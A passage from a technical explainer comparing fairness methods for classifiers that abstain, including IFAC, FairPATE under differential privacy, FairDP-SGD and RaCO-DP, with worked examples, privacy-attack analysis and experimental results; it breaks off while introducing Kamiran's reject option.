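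IFAC consistently narrowed the gap on the income data, but the remaining 27 points is still a large disparity, and IFAC sets no limit on it. Most of the improvement came from white men, whose rate of high-income predictions with the random forest fell from 43% to 36%. The rate rose from 17% to 20% for white women and stayed at 9% for Black women. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 78% without refusals and 83% when refusing only for uncertainty. The Wisconsin results were weaker, and with XGBoost IFAC did no better than the plain threshold. According to the paper, this was because the test for unfairness was too strict. With a looser test, the random forest's rates became nearly equal across groups.

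IFAC's main advantage is that a reviewer can see why it refused a prediction. The paper describes two Black women in management whom the model predicted to have low incomes. Many of the white men most similar to the first woman earned more, but they also had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might accept the prediction. The men compared with the second woman had the same education and hours as she did, which gives a reviewer reason to overturn her prediction.

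In *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC*, Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti present an interface that shows the suspect subgroup, the two sets of similar people, and any characteristics that differ. In one case, a married woman in her fifties working in medical services had a discrimination score of 0.8, meaning that the share of high earners was 80 percentage points higher among the similar white men than among the other similar people. Each set contained only five people, so one more or one fewer high earner in either set would change the score by 0.2. They describe the interface as a prototype for one task, and reviewers can't yet change decisions in it. It has not yet been tested whether the reasons lead to better decisions.

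### Fixed rules compared with running counts

After the cold start, a filter with running counts limits the gap in the decisions people received, provided it checks every group and outcome. For fixed rules, Schreuder and Chzhen's bound holds with high probability for rates in the population the sample came from, and FASI's holds for an average over many batches. A fixed rule that gives both groups the same long-run approval rate can still produce a gap by chance over a small number of answers. But it needs no cold start, so it works from the first applicant.

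The order of arrival no longer matters either. Under Schreuder and Chzhen's rule, two applicants from the same group with the same score get the same result, apart from the tiny noise. FASI is a partial exception. A person's position within the batch makes no difference, but their R-value depends on the other people in it, so the same person could get a decision in one batch and an indecision in another.

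Applicants with the same score can still get different results depending on their group. In the lender's example, someone with a score of 0.6 gets no answer in group A and an approval in group B. The filter with running counts also uses group membership, but a fixed rule makes the difference explicit as two cutoffs, which are easier to audit and easier for a refused applicant to challenge.

The biggest weakness of a fixed rule is that it doesn't adapt when the population changes. Suppose the lender refuses 20% of each group as before, and a recession then lowers every score in group A by 0.1. Group A's answered rate falls from 50% to 34% while group B's stays at 50%, and the rule does nothing to correct the 16-point gap. Coverage is still 80% in both groups, so a lender that monitors only coverage wouldn't notice. A lender using running counts would eventually detect the gap and start refusing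 decisions that widen it, though slowly if it had never reset the counts.

The lender can refit Schreuder and Chzhen's rule every month because this requires only recent applications, not their outcomes. Refitting FASI is slower because the lender has to wait for loans to be repaid or default. Each refit also brings back some dependence on timing, since an applicant refused in March might have received an answer in April.

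A lender could also combine the two approaches, using a fixed rule for most refusals and running counts as a backup. The fixed rule would keep the groups' rates close together in normal conditions, so the counts would rarely cause a refusal and the order of arrival would rarely matter. If the population changed, the counts would still keep the gap within the margin until the lender refitted the rule. The lender would have to plan for these refusals in addition to the share chosen in advance.

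## Refusing queries when the training data must stay private

A filter with running counts works with any model, but Yaghini and colleagues designed theirs for models trained on sensitive data. Their example is a model that a private company builds to read chest X-rays for regional hospitals. Regulators want to limit both what the model reveals about the patients in its training data and how differently it treats groups. Protecting the patients' privacy can upset the balance between groups, and balancing the groups can weaken the privacy protection.

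### Differential privacy

Models can memorise details of their training data and later reveal them. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that the result of training would be almost as likely without any one person's record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set R of possible results,

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R) + δ

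The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the probability of a result. With ε at 1, a record can make a result about 2.7 times as likely, and with ε at 3, about 20 times. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails, often around 1 in 100,000.

### Teachers and a student

Yaghini and colleagues used PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a method from *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). PATE splits the private data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers then vote on labels for a public, unlabeled dataset. PATE adds random noise to the vote counts and gives each item the label with the highest noisy count. A new model, called the student, learns from the labeled public data, and the operator releases only the student.

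Each person's record trains only one teacher, so it can change only one vote, and the noise hides a change that small. Every label still reveals a little about the private data. The operator therefore adds up the privacy loss from the labels and stops labeling when the total reaches the budget. After that, the student can answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss, because it never uses the private data directly.

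Close votes cost the most privacy, since a single teacher could have changed the result. They are also the most likely to be wrong. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, therefore withheld labels when the teachers disagreed too much. On photographs of house numbers, the original method labelled 500 images for an ε of 5.04, and the student was 82.7% accurate. The selective version labelled 3,098 images for an ε of 4.96, and accuracy rose to 91.6%. (Part of the improvement came from switching to a type of noise with fewer extreme values.)

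FairPATE adds its disparity check to this selective version.

### How noise upsets the balance

In the UTKFace experiments of Yaghini and colleagues, 100 teachers voted on whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. The noise in each vote count had a standard deviation of 15. If one label leads by d votes and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the noise reverses the result is

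1 − Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 teachers and a σ of 15, this gives:

| Vote | Chance of a reversed label |
|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | About 1 in a million |
| 70 to 30 | 3% |
| 60 to 40 | 17% |
| 55 to 45 | 32% |

Yaghini and colleagues call the resulting change in the labels a label shift. This shift is why balanced data can still lead to unbalanced predictions.

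Reversed labels can widen the gap between groups when noise affects the groups differently. If noise reverses a random 10% of labels in both groups, a 20-point gap shrinks to 16 points. But suppose 20% of each group should get a positive label, and noise reverses a random 10% of group B's labels and none of group A's. Group B loses 2 points of positive labels and gains 8, so its rate rises to 26% and a 6-point gap appears.

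There are good reasons to expect such differences. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) explains that each teacher learns from only a few members of a small group. The teachers pick up different chance patterns, so they disagree more often about people in that group, and noise reverses close votes more easily than lopsided ones.

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, show on four tabular datasets and UTKFace that PATE's noise can reduce accuracy more in some groups than in others. Using more teachers reduces the effect of the noise but leaves each teacher less data to learn from. With a σ of 50, noise reverses a unanimous vote 39% of the time with 20 teachers and 1.7% of the time with 150. They measured accuracy, not the rate of positive labels, so their results support the explanation but don't show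 how much demographic parity worsens.

PATE may still affect groups less unequally than the main alternative, DP-SGD, which adds noise at each step of training. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) compared the two on images of digits, with groups of different sizes. According to Yaghini and colleagues, it found that PATE's effects were less unequal, but it used only 10 teachers, whereas the original PATE experiments used 250.

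### The privacy cost of balancing the data first

An operator could balance the private data before training by deleting records from the larger group. This can weaken the privacy guarantee because one person's presence affects which other records remain. Yaghini and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can weaken the guarantee in Theorem 3.1.

Suppose the private data contain 200 approved applicants from group A and 94 from group B. With a margin of 0.10, the pre-processor in the proof keeps all 94 from group B and the first 114 from group A. If one more approved applicant from group B joins the data, it keeps 95 and 116. Adding one person therefore changes three records in the training set, but the training method hides the effect of only one record.

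The theorem covers the general case. If the training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private on its own, then balancing and training together are (Kε, K × e^(Kε) × δ)-differentially private, where

K = 2 + ⌈2γ / (1 − γ)⌉

and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. When γ is 0.10, the fraction is 0.22, which rounds up to 1, so K is 3 and ε triples. K is also 3 for every other margin above zero and up to one third, so tightening the margin from 0.10 to 0.01 doesn't change the privacy cost.

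Tripling ε weakens the guarantee considerably. If ε starts at 1, one record can make a result 20 times as likely after balancing, up from 2.7 times, and δ grows by a factor of 60. If ε starts at 3, it rises to 9 and almost no guarantee remains, because a δ of 0.00001 becomes 0.24.

The theorem assumes that:

- there are only two groups;
- the pre-processor works on the whole dataset at once, without a cold start;
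- it considers records in a fixed order that depends only on their contents, such as the pixel values of images.

With a fixed order, adding a person affects only a few records near the cutoff. If adding someone reshuffled the whole dataset, it could change hundreds of deletions.

The proof also uses a different measure of balance from the filter. For each label, it compares how many people in each group have that label, while demographic parity compares the proportion of each group that has it. Suppose group A has 900 people and group B has 100, with half of each group approved. Demographic parity already holds, but the pre-processor in the proof would compare group A's 450 approvals with group B's 50 and delete 389 of group A's. The value of K therefore applies only to this pre-processor, and an operator who balanced approval rates would need a separate proof.

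The theorem gives an upper limit, so the actual loss of privacy may be smaller. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) derives tighter limits for other ways of preparing data, such as filling in missing values and removing duplicates. But such losses can occur in practice. Hu and colleagues cite an attack by Debenedetti and colleagues that exploited the removal of duplicates and increased the measured privacy loss more than fivefold.

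Yaghini and colleagues suggest measuring disparity on unlabelled public data instead, which uses none of the privacy budget. This avoids the privacy loss in Theorem 3.1, but noise added later can still reverse labels.

### The aggregator step by step

FairPATE checks disparity after the noisy vote and before the student learns from the label. Its aggregator, called Confident&Fair-GNMax, handles each public photograph as follows, with the settings for UTKFace:

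1. **Agreement check.** It takes the vote count of the leading label, adds noise with a standard deviation of 40, and compares the result with a threshold of 50. If the result is lower, the photograph gets no label.
2. **Noisy vote.** It adds new noise, with a standard deviation of 15, to each label's original count and picks the label with the higher result.
3. **Disparity check.** It applies the running-count test described earlier, including the cold start, to the label.
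4. **Answer or refusal.** If the label passes, the student trains on it. If not, the student gets no label for that photograph.

On UTKFace, the agreement check removes few close votes. With 100 teachers and two labels, the leading label always has at least 50 votes, so an even split passes half the time and a unanimous vote passes 89% of the time. Papernot and colleagues looked for thresholds between 60% and 80% of the number of teachers, which would separate close votes from clear ones better. Yaghini and colleagues varied the threshold and confirmed that raising it also produces fewer labels.

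### What a fairness refusal costs

The disparity check adds no privacy cost because of a rule called post-processing: a calculation that uses only the output of a differentially private method can't weaken its guarantee. The check uses the noisy label, the group of the person in the public photograph, and the counts of earlier noisy labels. It doesn't use the private data or the original votes. (This requires the public data to include each person's group. If the teachers had to predict it from their private data, those predictions would have a privacy cost too.)

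Yaghini and colleagues also argue that refusing at this stage saves privacy budget. In PATE, refusing a query uses much less of the budget than answering it. If the student's operator instead received every label and then discarded those that widened the gap, the budget used on the discarded labels would be wasted. They say FairPATE can answer more queries with the budget it saves, and use this to explain why its students were more accurate than those from the discarding method when the privacy budget was high and the margin was tight.

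This argument works for refusals at the agreement check, but probably not for refusals at the disparity check. Papernot and colleagues count a privacy loss for the agreement check on every query, and another for the noisy vote on every query that passes. The disparity check comes after the noisy vote, so by then the aggregator has already incurred both losses.

A refusal also reveals something about the vote. With two labels and a long enough cold start, the disparity check can block at most one label for any photograph. Someone who knows the counts and that the disparity check caused the refusal can work out the withheld label. Even if the aggregator hides the reason, the chance of a refusal depends on how the teachers voted.

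If the operator counts every noisy vote against the privacy budget, refusing inside the aggregator uses exactly as much of the budget as producing the label and discarding it. If Yaghini and colleagues counted less privacy loss for disparity refusals, as their explanation suggests, the ε they report is too low, and some of the accuracy advantage may come from this undercounting.

An operator could save privacy budget by skipping some queries before the teachers vote. In another version of PATE, Papernot and colleagues let a partly trained student make its own predictions first. These predictions use no privacy budget, because the student learned only from public data and private labels. FairPATE could use such a student to predict each photograph's label and skip photographs likely to fail the disparity check, though some predictions would be wrong.

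### Why the student needs its own filter

Balanced training labels don't guarantee balanced decisions from the student, because it makes its own predictions about people it hasn't encountered. The aggregator's refusals also cause a label shift, because they leave out photographs whose labels would have widened the gap, but similar people still send queries once the student is in use.

FairPATE therefore gives the student its own filter. By the post-processing rule, this adds no privacy cost for the people in the training data.

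Yaghini and colleagues tested whether the filter was necessary by training FairPATE students on UTKFace with various margins and privacy budgets, and comparing the results with and without the filter. Without it, the students covered a narrower range of disparities that excluded the smallest ones. The filter let them reach small disparities and keep their accuracy, but they answered fewer queries. At a disparity of 0.01, one student with the filter answered 78% of queries and was 83.8% accurate, with an ε of 8.65.

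The comparison is a plot without exact figures, so it shows the size of the effect only roughly. It also doesn't show how much the aggregator's disparity check contributes, because the experiment removed only the student's filter. That filter enforces the margin with or without the aggregator's check, so the check is useful only if it makes the student more accurate or reduces the number of people the student later refuses.

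### Whom the guarantee protects

The privacy guarantee covers the people whose records trained the teachers, but not the people in the public dataset or those who send queries.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate an attack on people who are the subject of queries. The attacker sends the same query to the teachers many times. Because PATE adds new noise each time, the attacker can work out the vote split from how often each label comes back. With 100 teachers and a σ of 15, if a label comes back 83% of the time, the vote was about 60 to 40. More noise makes the attack easier, because without noise every answer would be the same and the attacker would learn only which label had the most votes. The attack stayed within PATE's usual privacy budgets, since it reveals little about any one person in the training data.

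The vote can provide evidence of facts that the query doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict income from US census data with the education columns removed. They guessed that a person had a PhD if fewer than 75% of the models agreed on that person's income. In a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of the people they flagged had one. Only about 1% of people in the full dataset had PhDs, and at that rate about 3% of those flagged would have one. The rule is therefore a weak test for any one person, although Wang and colleagues expect more sophisticated attacks to do better.

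An operator can prevent this attack by letting the public query only the student, as FairPATE does. An ordinary student gives the same prediction every time, so repeating a query doesn't reveal the teachers' votes.

The student's filter, however, can reveal other people's decisions, because its counts contain no noise. Suppose group A has 30 approvals out of 55 answers, group B has 25 out of 55, and the margin is 10 points. Someone from group A applies. An attacker who knows the counts then submits a group A application that the model is sure to approve. If the first person was approved, releasing the attacker's approval would widen the gap to 10.7 points, so the filter refuses the query. If the first person was denied, the gap would be 8.9 points, so the filter releases the approval. The attacker can therefore infer the first person's result with certainty from whether the filter refuses.

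A filter with exact counts would fail a stricter definition of privacy, which covers queries as well as training data. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) requires a system to protect both, even if an attacker chooses other queries in response to earlier answers. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) describes the requirement for a single query: an attacker who controls every other input and sees every other prediction must not learn much about it.

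Adding noise to the counts would help, but the margin would then hold only approximately. Noise with a standard deviation of five people would typically shift a group's approval rate by half a percentage point after 1,000 answers, but by 10 percentage points after 50, which is as large as the margin in the example. The filter also checks its counts at every query, and protecting people across many checks takes more noise than protecting them in one.

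## Comparing refusal with fairness constraints in training

A designer can also try to narrow the gap between groups by adding a fairness constraint during training. A model trained this way answers every query and keeps no running counts, so an attacker can't use refusals to work out another applicant's result. But the designer has less control over the final gap than with refusal, and the constraint can make the model less accurate.

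### Adding a penalty for disparity

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. FairDP-SGD, which Yaghini and colleagues tested alongside FairPATE, adds a penalty, so that training minimises

loss + λ × (largest disparity for any group and outcome)

The designer chooses the weight λ in advance. If λ is 1, training will narrow the gap by one point whenever this adds less than 0.01 to the loss. Where it stops depends on the data, so the same weight might leave a gap of 3 points on one dataset and 12 on another. Yaghini and colleagues trained many models and measured the gap in each.

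Decisions switch abruptly between "approve" and "deny", so a small change in the parameters usually leaves the gap exactly the same and gives training no direction. FairDP-SGD therefore replaces each decision with a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly. A setting called the temperature controls how closely this number matches the real decision. Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a 55% probability of repaying and everyone in group B 45%. It approves all of group A and none of group B, a gap of 100 points. At a temperature of 1, the smooth version counts each person as 0.55 or 0.45 of an approval, so the gap is 10 points. At 0.01, the value Yaghini and colleagues give as an example, the smooth gap is almost exactly 100 points, but only people right at the borderline affect the direction of training.

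FairDP-SGD builds on DP-SGD, which protects privacy during training. At each step, DP-SGD calculates how each person's record would change the parameters, shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length (clipping), and adds noise to the total. To save privacy budget, FairDP-SGD measures disparity on public data, which must include each person's group but doesn't need to include the right answers.

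FairDP-SGD adds the gradient of the fairness penalty to each person's gradient before clipping, which may weaken the method. A heavy penalty can take up most of the length that clipping allows and leave little room for improving accuracy. Because the penalty is computed from public data, the algorithm could add it after clipping with no loss of privacy.

### Letting the penalty grow until the gap closes

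RaCO-DP, a method from Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, lets the designer set the margin γ directly. (The machine-learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2026.) It measures disparity with the same formula as FairPATE and gives every combination of group and outcome its own weight, called a multiplier. Training minimises

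loss + the sum of λⱼ × (Γⱼ − γ)

where Γⱼ is the disparity for combination j and λⱼ is its multiplier. This expression is called a Lagrangian. The multipliers start at zero, and after each step the algorithm updates them:

new λⱼ = old λⱼ + η × (Γⱼ − γ), or zero if that is negative

The constant η sets how fast the multipliers change. Suppose γ is 0.10, η is 0.1, and the disparity in group A's approvals is 0.20. The multiplier grows by 0.01 per step and reaches 1 after 100 steps if the disparity doesn't change. Once the disparity falls to 0.08, the multiplier shrinks by 0.002 per step. Training thus searches for the weight that the designer of a FairDP-SGD model has to find by trial and error.

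Each step uses a random batch of private records. RaCO-DP counts how many people in each group get each outcome, using smoothed decisions, and adds noise to the counts. It uses the same noisy counts for the multipliers and for the fairness part of the parameter update, so they add to the privacy loss only once. Each person adds a total of only one to the counts, so a small amount of noise can hide their contribution. Rare groups are a problem because the noise can be as large as their counts. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a batch of 500 contains about five of its members.

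Training data usually include true outcomes, so RaCO-DP can also limit differences in error rates, which a live filter can't measure when a query arrives. In one test, an ordinary model trained on heart-disease data was 90% accurate but missed 90% of the positive cases. A model trained with RaCO-DP missed 60% of them and was 87.5% accurate. A lender would benefit less because its records lack outcomes for the people it denied.

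### The FairPATE experiments

Yaghini and colleagues tested their methods on five sets of images:

| Dataset | Prediction | Sensitive attribute | Groups | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Handwritten digit | Colour | 2 | 60,000 |
| CelebA | Smiling or not | Gender | 2 | 202,599 |
| FairFace | Gender | Race | 7 | 97,698 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 5 | 23,705 |
| CheXpert | Disease in a chest X-ray | Race | 3 | 152,847 |

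The main results table covers only ColorMNIST and UTKFace. It compares FairPATE and FairDP-SGD with two other systems based on PATE, in which teacher models label public data to train a student model. One adds the FairDP-SGD penalty during the student's training. The other uses pre-processing, which keeps labels that would widen the gap between groups out of the student's training data.

All four systems in the table also apply the refusal filter when they answer queries, so the table compares ways to train a model that will be used with the filter. It doesn't compare refusal with an in-training constraint used alone.

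These are the UTKFace results at a disparity of 0.01. The last column, calculated here, multiplies accuracy by coverage:

| System | Privacy budget (ε) | Accuracy | Coverage | Correct answers per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairPATE | 8.65 | 83.8% | 78% | 65 |
| FairDP-SGD | 8.0 | 81.2% | 72% | 58 |
| PATE with in-training penalty | 10.0 | 81.4% | 74% | 60 |
| PATE with pre-processing | 10.0 | 82.6% | 82% | 68 |

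FairPATE has the highest accuracy, but pre-processing gives more correct answers because it refuses fewer people. FairPATE beats both systems that use a penalty, and it beats the PATE version with a smaller privacy budget. The difference in budgets slightly favours pre-processing, but a budget of 8 is already a weak guarantee. It allows one person's record to make a result almost 3,000 times as likely.

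The order changes on ColorMNIST, again at a disparity of 0.01:

| System | Privacy budget (ε) | Accuracy | Coverage | Correct answers per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairPATE | 2.88 | 85.6% | 62% | 53.1 |
| FairDP-SGD | 1.0 | 85.4% | 64% | 54.7 |
| PATE with in-training penalty | 2.88 | 84.6% | 63% | 53.3 |
| PATE with pre-processing | 2.88 | 80.9% | 69% | 55.8 |

Ranking the methods by correct answers instead of accuracy moves FairPATE from first to last and pre-processing from last to first. FairPATE clearly loses its lead, but its last place isn't certain because the published coverage figures are rounded to whole percentages. FairDP-SGD arguably did best on this dataset, since it came within about a point of pre-processing with a much smaller privacy budget. With ε at 1 and a looser disparity bound of 0.10, it answered every query with 88.8% accuracy, while FairPATE reached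 73.8%.

The table's rankings are less reliable for two reasons. Yaghini and colleagues selected each entry by fixing the disparity and then taking the most accurate model, with coverage secondary, so a different model from the same method might have given more correct answers. The table also has no margins of error, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

Pre-processing's lead may not carry over to other data either. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026), two in-training methods tended to offer better trade-offs between accuracy and parity than the paper's own pre-processing method. This matches the paper's prediction, because in-training methods adjust the model's decisions directly. The paper recommends pre-processing mainly for practical reasons, such as letting data suppliers address fairness before others build models.

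### Why accuracy flatters refusal

Accuracy on answered queries excludes the people whose queries were refused. Imposing a fairness constraint during training leads to wrong answers, which lower this accuracy, whereas a filter mostly leaves queries unanswered, which doesn't. Comparing the two methods on accuracy therefore misses most of the filter's downside.

FairDP-SGD's own results on UTKFace show how much this can hide. At a disparity of 0.10, it was 81.3% accurate and answered 96% of queries. At 0.01, it was 81.2% accurate and answered 72%. Judged by accuracy, the tighter limit was almost free, but the number of correct answers fell from 78 to 58 per 100 queries. (The privacy budget also fell, from 10 to 8, which may account for a little of the difference.)

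Counting correct answers per query has the opposite bias, because it scores a refusal the same as a mistake. A model that labelled every photograph "man" would have no disparity. If half the photographs showed men, it would get 50 out of 100 right, only 8 fewer than FairDP-SGD at the tighter limit. It would also get 50 wrong, compared with about 14 for FairDP-SGD.

The effect of a refusal depends on what happens to the person next. If someone else decides the refused cases and gets a share v of them right, then on UTKFace FairPATE produces 65.4 + 22v correct decisions per 100 queries and pre-processing produces 67.7 + 18v. FairPATE produces more if v is above about 0.6, which isn't much better than guessing between two answers. It produces more than both penalty-based systems for any v. If refused people get no decision, v is zero and pre-processing produces the most correct decisions.

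### How coverage changes with the margin

If the model's own gap is 20 points, the long-run formula for two equal groups matches FairPATE's coverage on UTKFace at ε = 3, which is 84% at a margin of 0.05 and up to 89% at 0.10. At a margin of 0.01, the formula predicts 81%, slightly above the 78% in the table.

This match may be partly luck, since UTKFace has five racial groups of unequal size and the 78% comes from a model with a different privacy budget. But a 20-point gap is plausible, because in the part of the table that favours accuracy, FairPATE had a disparity of 0.20 while answering 97% of queries, so the filter was refusing few queries.

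The formula greatly underestimates how many queries go unanswered on ColorMNIST. FairPATE answered at least 99% of queries at a disparity of 0.10, which suggests that its own gap was about 10 points. With that gap, the formula predicts that a margin of 0.01 would leave 9% of queries unanswered, but the actual figure was 38%.

The likely reason is that ColorMNIST has ten possible answers, and the largest gap for any one answer can understate how much the groups differ overall. Suppose a model predicts each of five digits for 14% of red images and 6% of green ones, and each of the other five for 6% of red images and 14% of green ones. No gap exceeds 8 points, but to equalize the rates, the filter has to cut each 14% to 6%, which leaves 60% of queries answered. When a model has many possible outcomes, its operator should expect far more refusals than the largest gap suggests.

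### Models that answer everyone

Yaghini and colleagues also ran FairDP-SGD on UTKFace without the filter, which is the closest they came to testing an in-training constraint alone. A heavier penalty reduced both the gaps and accuracy, and at the smallest gaps the model was useless. With the filter, models could reach small gaps and stay accurate. They describe this as coming "at the cost of answering slightly fewer queries", but the filtered FairDP-SGD model in the table left 28% of queries unanswered.

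RaCO-DP does much better at a moderate margin. On CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute, it trained a 6.4-million-parameter neural network to 90% accuracy with a 10-point gap and ε = 1. A version without privacy protection reached 95%. Both figures are averages over five runs. The model answers every query, so 90% accuracy means 90 correct answers per 100 queries.

That would be hard to match with a filter. Even with a 95% accurate model, the filter could refuse only about 5% of queries before correct answers fell below 90 per 100 queries. According to the long-run formula, a filter with a 10-point margin stays within that limit only if the model's own gap is below about 15 points. This assumes refusals don't change the accuracy of the remaining answers.

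No published study appears to compare RaCO-DP with a refusal filter. The RaCO-DP paper's baselines are earlier methods for private and fair learning. They don't include FairPATE, even though two of the paper's authors also worked on FairPATE and both projects used CelebA with gender as the sensitive attribute.

Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026) considered FairPATE and FairDP-SGD as baselines for the new method in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* but decided against them, partly for lack of reproducible implementations. Their other reasons are weaker because they misdescribe the two methods. Both methods train on data held in one place and were designed to trade off fairness, privacy and accuracy, but the paper describes them as designed for federated settings, where the data stay with many separate owners, and as handling at most two of the three goals.

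In-training constraints may not be the best way to achieve fairness while answering every query. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) took the most accurate model available and adjusted its decisions after training. This matched or beat the other methods in the study on every dataset and at every level of fairness. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found a similar result on the Adult dataset by trying 10,000 pairs of decision thresholds for the two groups. The best pairs clearly outperformed one in-training method. The study chose and tested these pairs on the same people, which favors the thresholds, but the effect should be small with about 40,000 people.

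### What each approach guarantees

A filter limits the gap between groups in the decisions it releases, while an in-training constraint only targets a gap measured on training data. In their workshop talk, Yaghini and colleagues argue for adding a filter because fairness during training doesn't guarantee fairness when the model is in use.

A model trained to keep the gap between groups within a limit can still exceed it by chance. If the model's long-run gap is exactly 10 points, the gap will exceed 10 points in about half of all samples. Suppose a lender makes 500 decisions in each of two groups and approves about half of each. To have a 95% chance of staying within 10 points, it would have to train the model to a long-run gap of about 5 points. With 5,000 decisions per group, it could aim for about 8 points.

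In tests on the Adult dataset, RaCO-DP consistently stayed within the preset margin, measured on actual decisions rather than smoothed ones. However, its proof shows only that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help much, not that the finished model satisfies the constraint. With a very strict privacy budget of 0.01, the gap on Adult averaged about 17 points and varied widely between runs.

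Clipping can also prevent RaCO-DP from meeting a constraint. In one test without privacy noise, Yaghini and colleagues required a model to miss no positive cases. With a clipping length of 2 or less, the model still missed more than 60% of positive cases. It met the requirement only when they raised the length to 12.5. A designer who sets γ directly therefore still has to check whether the finished model meets the constraint.

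Other tools also miss their disparity limits. *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) lets people choose a limit and then select a private model trained to meet it. With ε at 1, the selected models met the limit on three of five datasets. On the other two, the gaps were 6 and 7 points, above the limit of 5.

A refusal filter gives a firmer guarantee on group disparity than fairness constraints in training do, but the guarantee covers only the people it answers. When a model answers everyone, a 10-point gap in approval rates covers all applicants, and training can narrow it by raising the disadvantaged group's rate.

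### What each needs when a query arrives

Unlike a filter, an in-training constraint requires group labels only for the training data, so the finished model doesn't need an applicant's race or gender as input. It also gives two identical applicants the same answer, regardless of who applied before them.

A method that doesn't use group membership at decision time can need much more data. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) compared an in-training method with one that adjusts decisions afterwards, using about 2,000 records. The adjustment method gave good accuracy and fairness with a meaningful privacy budget, but it needed each person's group to make a decision. The in-training method didn't need the group, but it couldn't match those results on so little data. According to the paper, it is likely to do better on large datasets, where the privacy noise matters less. A small lender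 that wants strong privacy may therefore have to use group membership when making decisions.

The in-training approach also requires control over training, so a lender that buys its model from a supplier can add a filter but not a penalty. The lender can change the filter's margin immediately, while changing an in-training target requires training another model. Training with a fairness constraint adds a modest amount of computing time. On Adult, one step of RaCO-DP took 0.064 milliseconds, compared with 0.037 for DP-SGD without a fairness constraint.

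### When applicants or thresholds change

An in-training constraint doesn't respond to changes after training. Suppose a lender trains a model to a gap of 8 points between groups, and a change in who applies later widens the gap to 25. The model keeps answering everyone despite the wider gap. A filter with a 10-point margin would start refusing queries once its counts reflected the change. The formula gives a long-run refusal rate of about 17%, so about one applicant in six would get no answer until someone repaired the model.

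Changing the decision threshold can have the same effect, even if the applicants don't change. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each group score above 0.5, so a lender that approves everyone above 0.5 has no gap in approval rates. Suppose also that 40 applicants in group A but only 10 in group B score above 0.8. If the lender runs short of money and raises the threshold to 0.8, a 30-point gap appears.

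*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) found this problem in practice. It tested an in-training constraint in four policy settings where an agency could help only a fixed number of people and so chose those with the highest scores. The constraint narrowed the disparities slightly in three settings and made them noticeably worse in the fourth, which concerned student outcomes. Training had applied the constraint at the model's original threshold, not at the one set by the agency's resources. Some other in-training methods give only a yes or no for each person, so the agency would have to choose at random among the people marked "yes", which would make its choices much less accurate.

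A filter would still hold its limit after the threshold changed, but it would respond to the lender's new 30-point gap with many refusals.

### Using both

If training narrows the model's own gap, the filter has less to refuse. The following invented example uses the long-run formula with a 10-point margin and assumes that refusals don't affect accuracy:

| Constraint in training | Model's gap | Accuracy | Refused | Correct answers per 100 queries |
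|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 90% | 11% | 80 |
| Mild | 12 points | 88% | 2% | 86 |
| Strong | 8 points | 85% | 0% | 85 |

The mild constraint prevents most of the refusals but lowers accuracy by two points. The strong one prevents the rest but lowers accuracy by another three points, which slightly outweighs the gain. With other accuracy figures the strong constraint could be the better choice, so an operator would have to test several constraints.

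Research on changing decisions at run time supports the first part of this argument. Cano and colleagues found that their system, which reverses decisions to stay within a fairness limit, lost less accuracy when the model had been trained to be fair. *Towards Responsible AI* attributes this to fewer interventions, and found that the choice of model mattered more at tighter limits. But it measured the loss relative to the same model without the intervention, so the figures leave out any accuracy the model lost through fair training.

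Combining the methods looks less attractive when a study counts the losses from both. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models with a fairness constraint until the gap reached a set level, then adjusted their decisions to narrow it further. On two datasets, the combination usually performed between the two methods used separately, with only slight improvements in some cases. Neither this study nor the research on reversing decisions used refusals, so the evidence for a refusal filter is indirect.

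The better reason to combine training constraints with refusal is that they fail in different circumstances. A lender could train its model to keep the gap between groups at 6 or 7 points and set the filter's limit at 10. In normal conditions the filter would rarely refuse anyone. If the applicants or the threshold changed, the filter would keep the gap within the limit, and the lender could treat a rise in refusals as a sign to retrain.

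Combining refusal with a training constraint makes less sense for a lender that handles few applications, because the refusal filter might never get enough data to move past its cold start. It is also unsuitable where everyone must get an answer or where the lender can't lawfully use group membership to make decisions. In these cases, the lender could train the model under a constraint, regularly check the gap between groups on a sample of applicants who agree to state their group, and retrain when the gap grows too wide.

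## Changing decisions instead of refusing them

An operator that has to answer everyone can still enforce a limit at run time by overriding some of the model's decisions, though an applicant may then get the opposite of what the model predicted. According to *Algorithmic Fairness*, overrides can enforce any fairness property with high confidence, under mild assumptions, if their downsides don't matter. The practical problem is to choose which decisions to change so that the downsides stay small.

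### Kamiran's critical region

The oldest of these methods is the version of the "reject option" that reassigns borderline cases by group. Kamiran and colleagues call the range of borderline scores the critical region.

If p is the model's probability of a favourable outcome, an applicant is in the critical region when

max(p, 1 − p) ≤ θ

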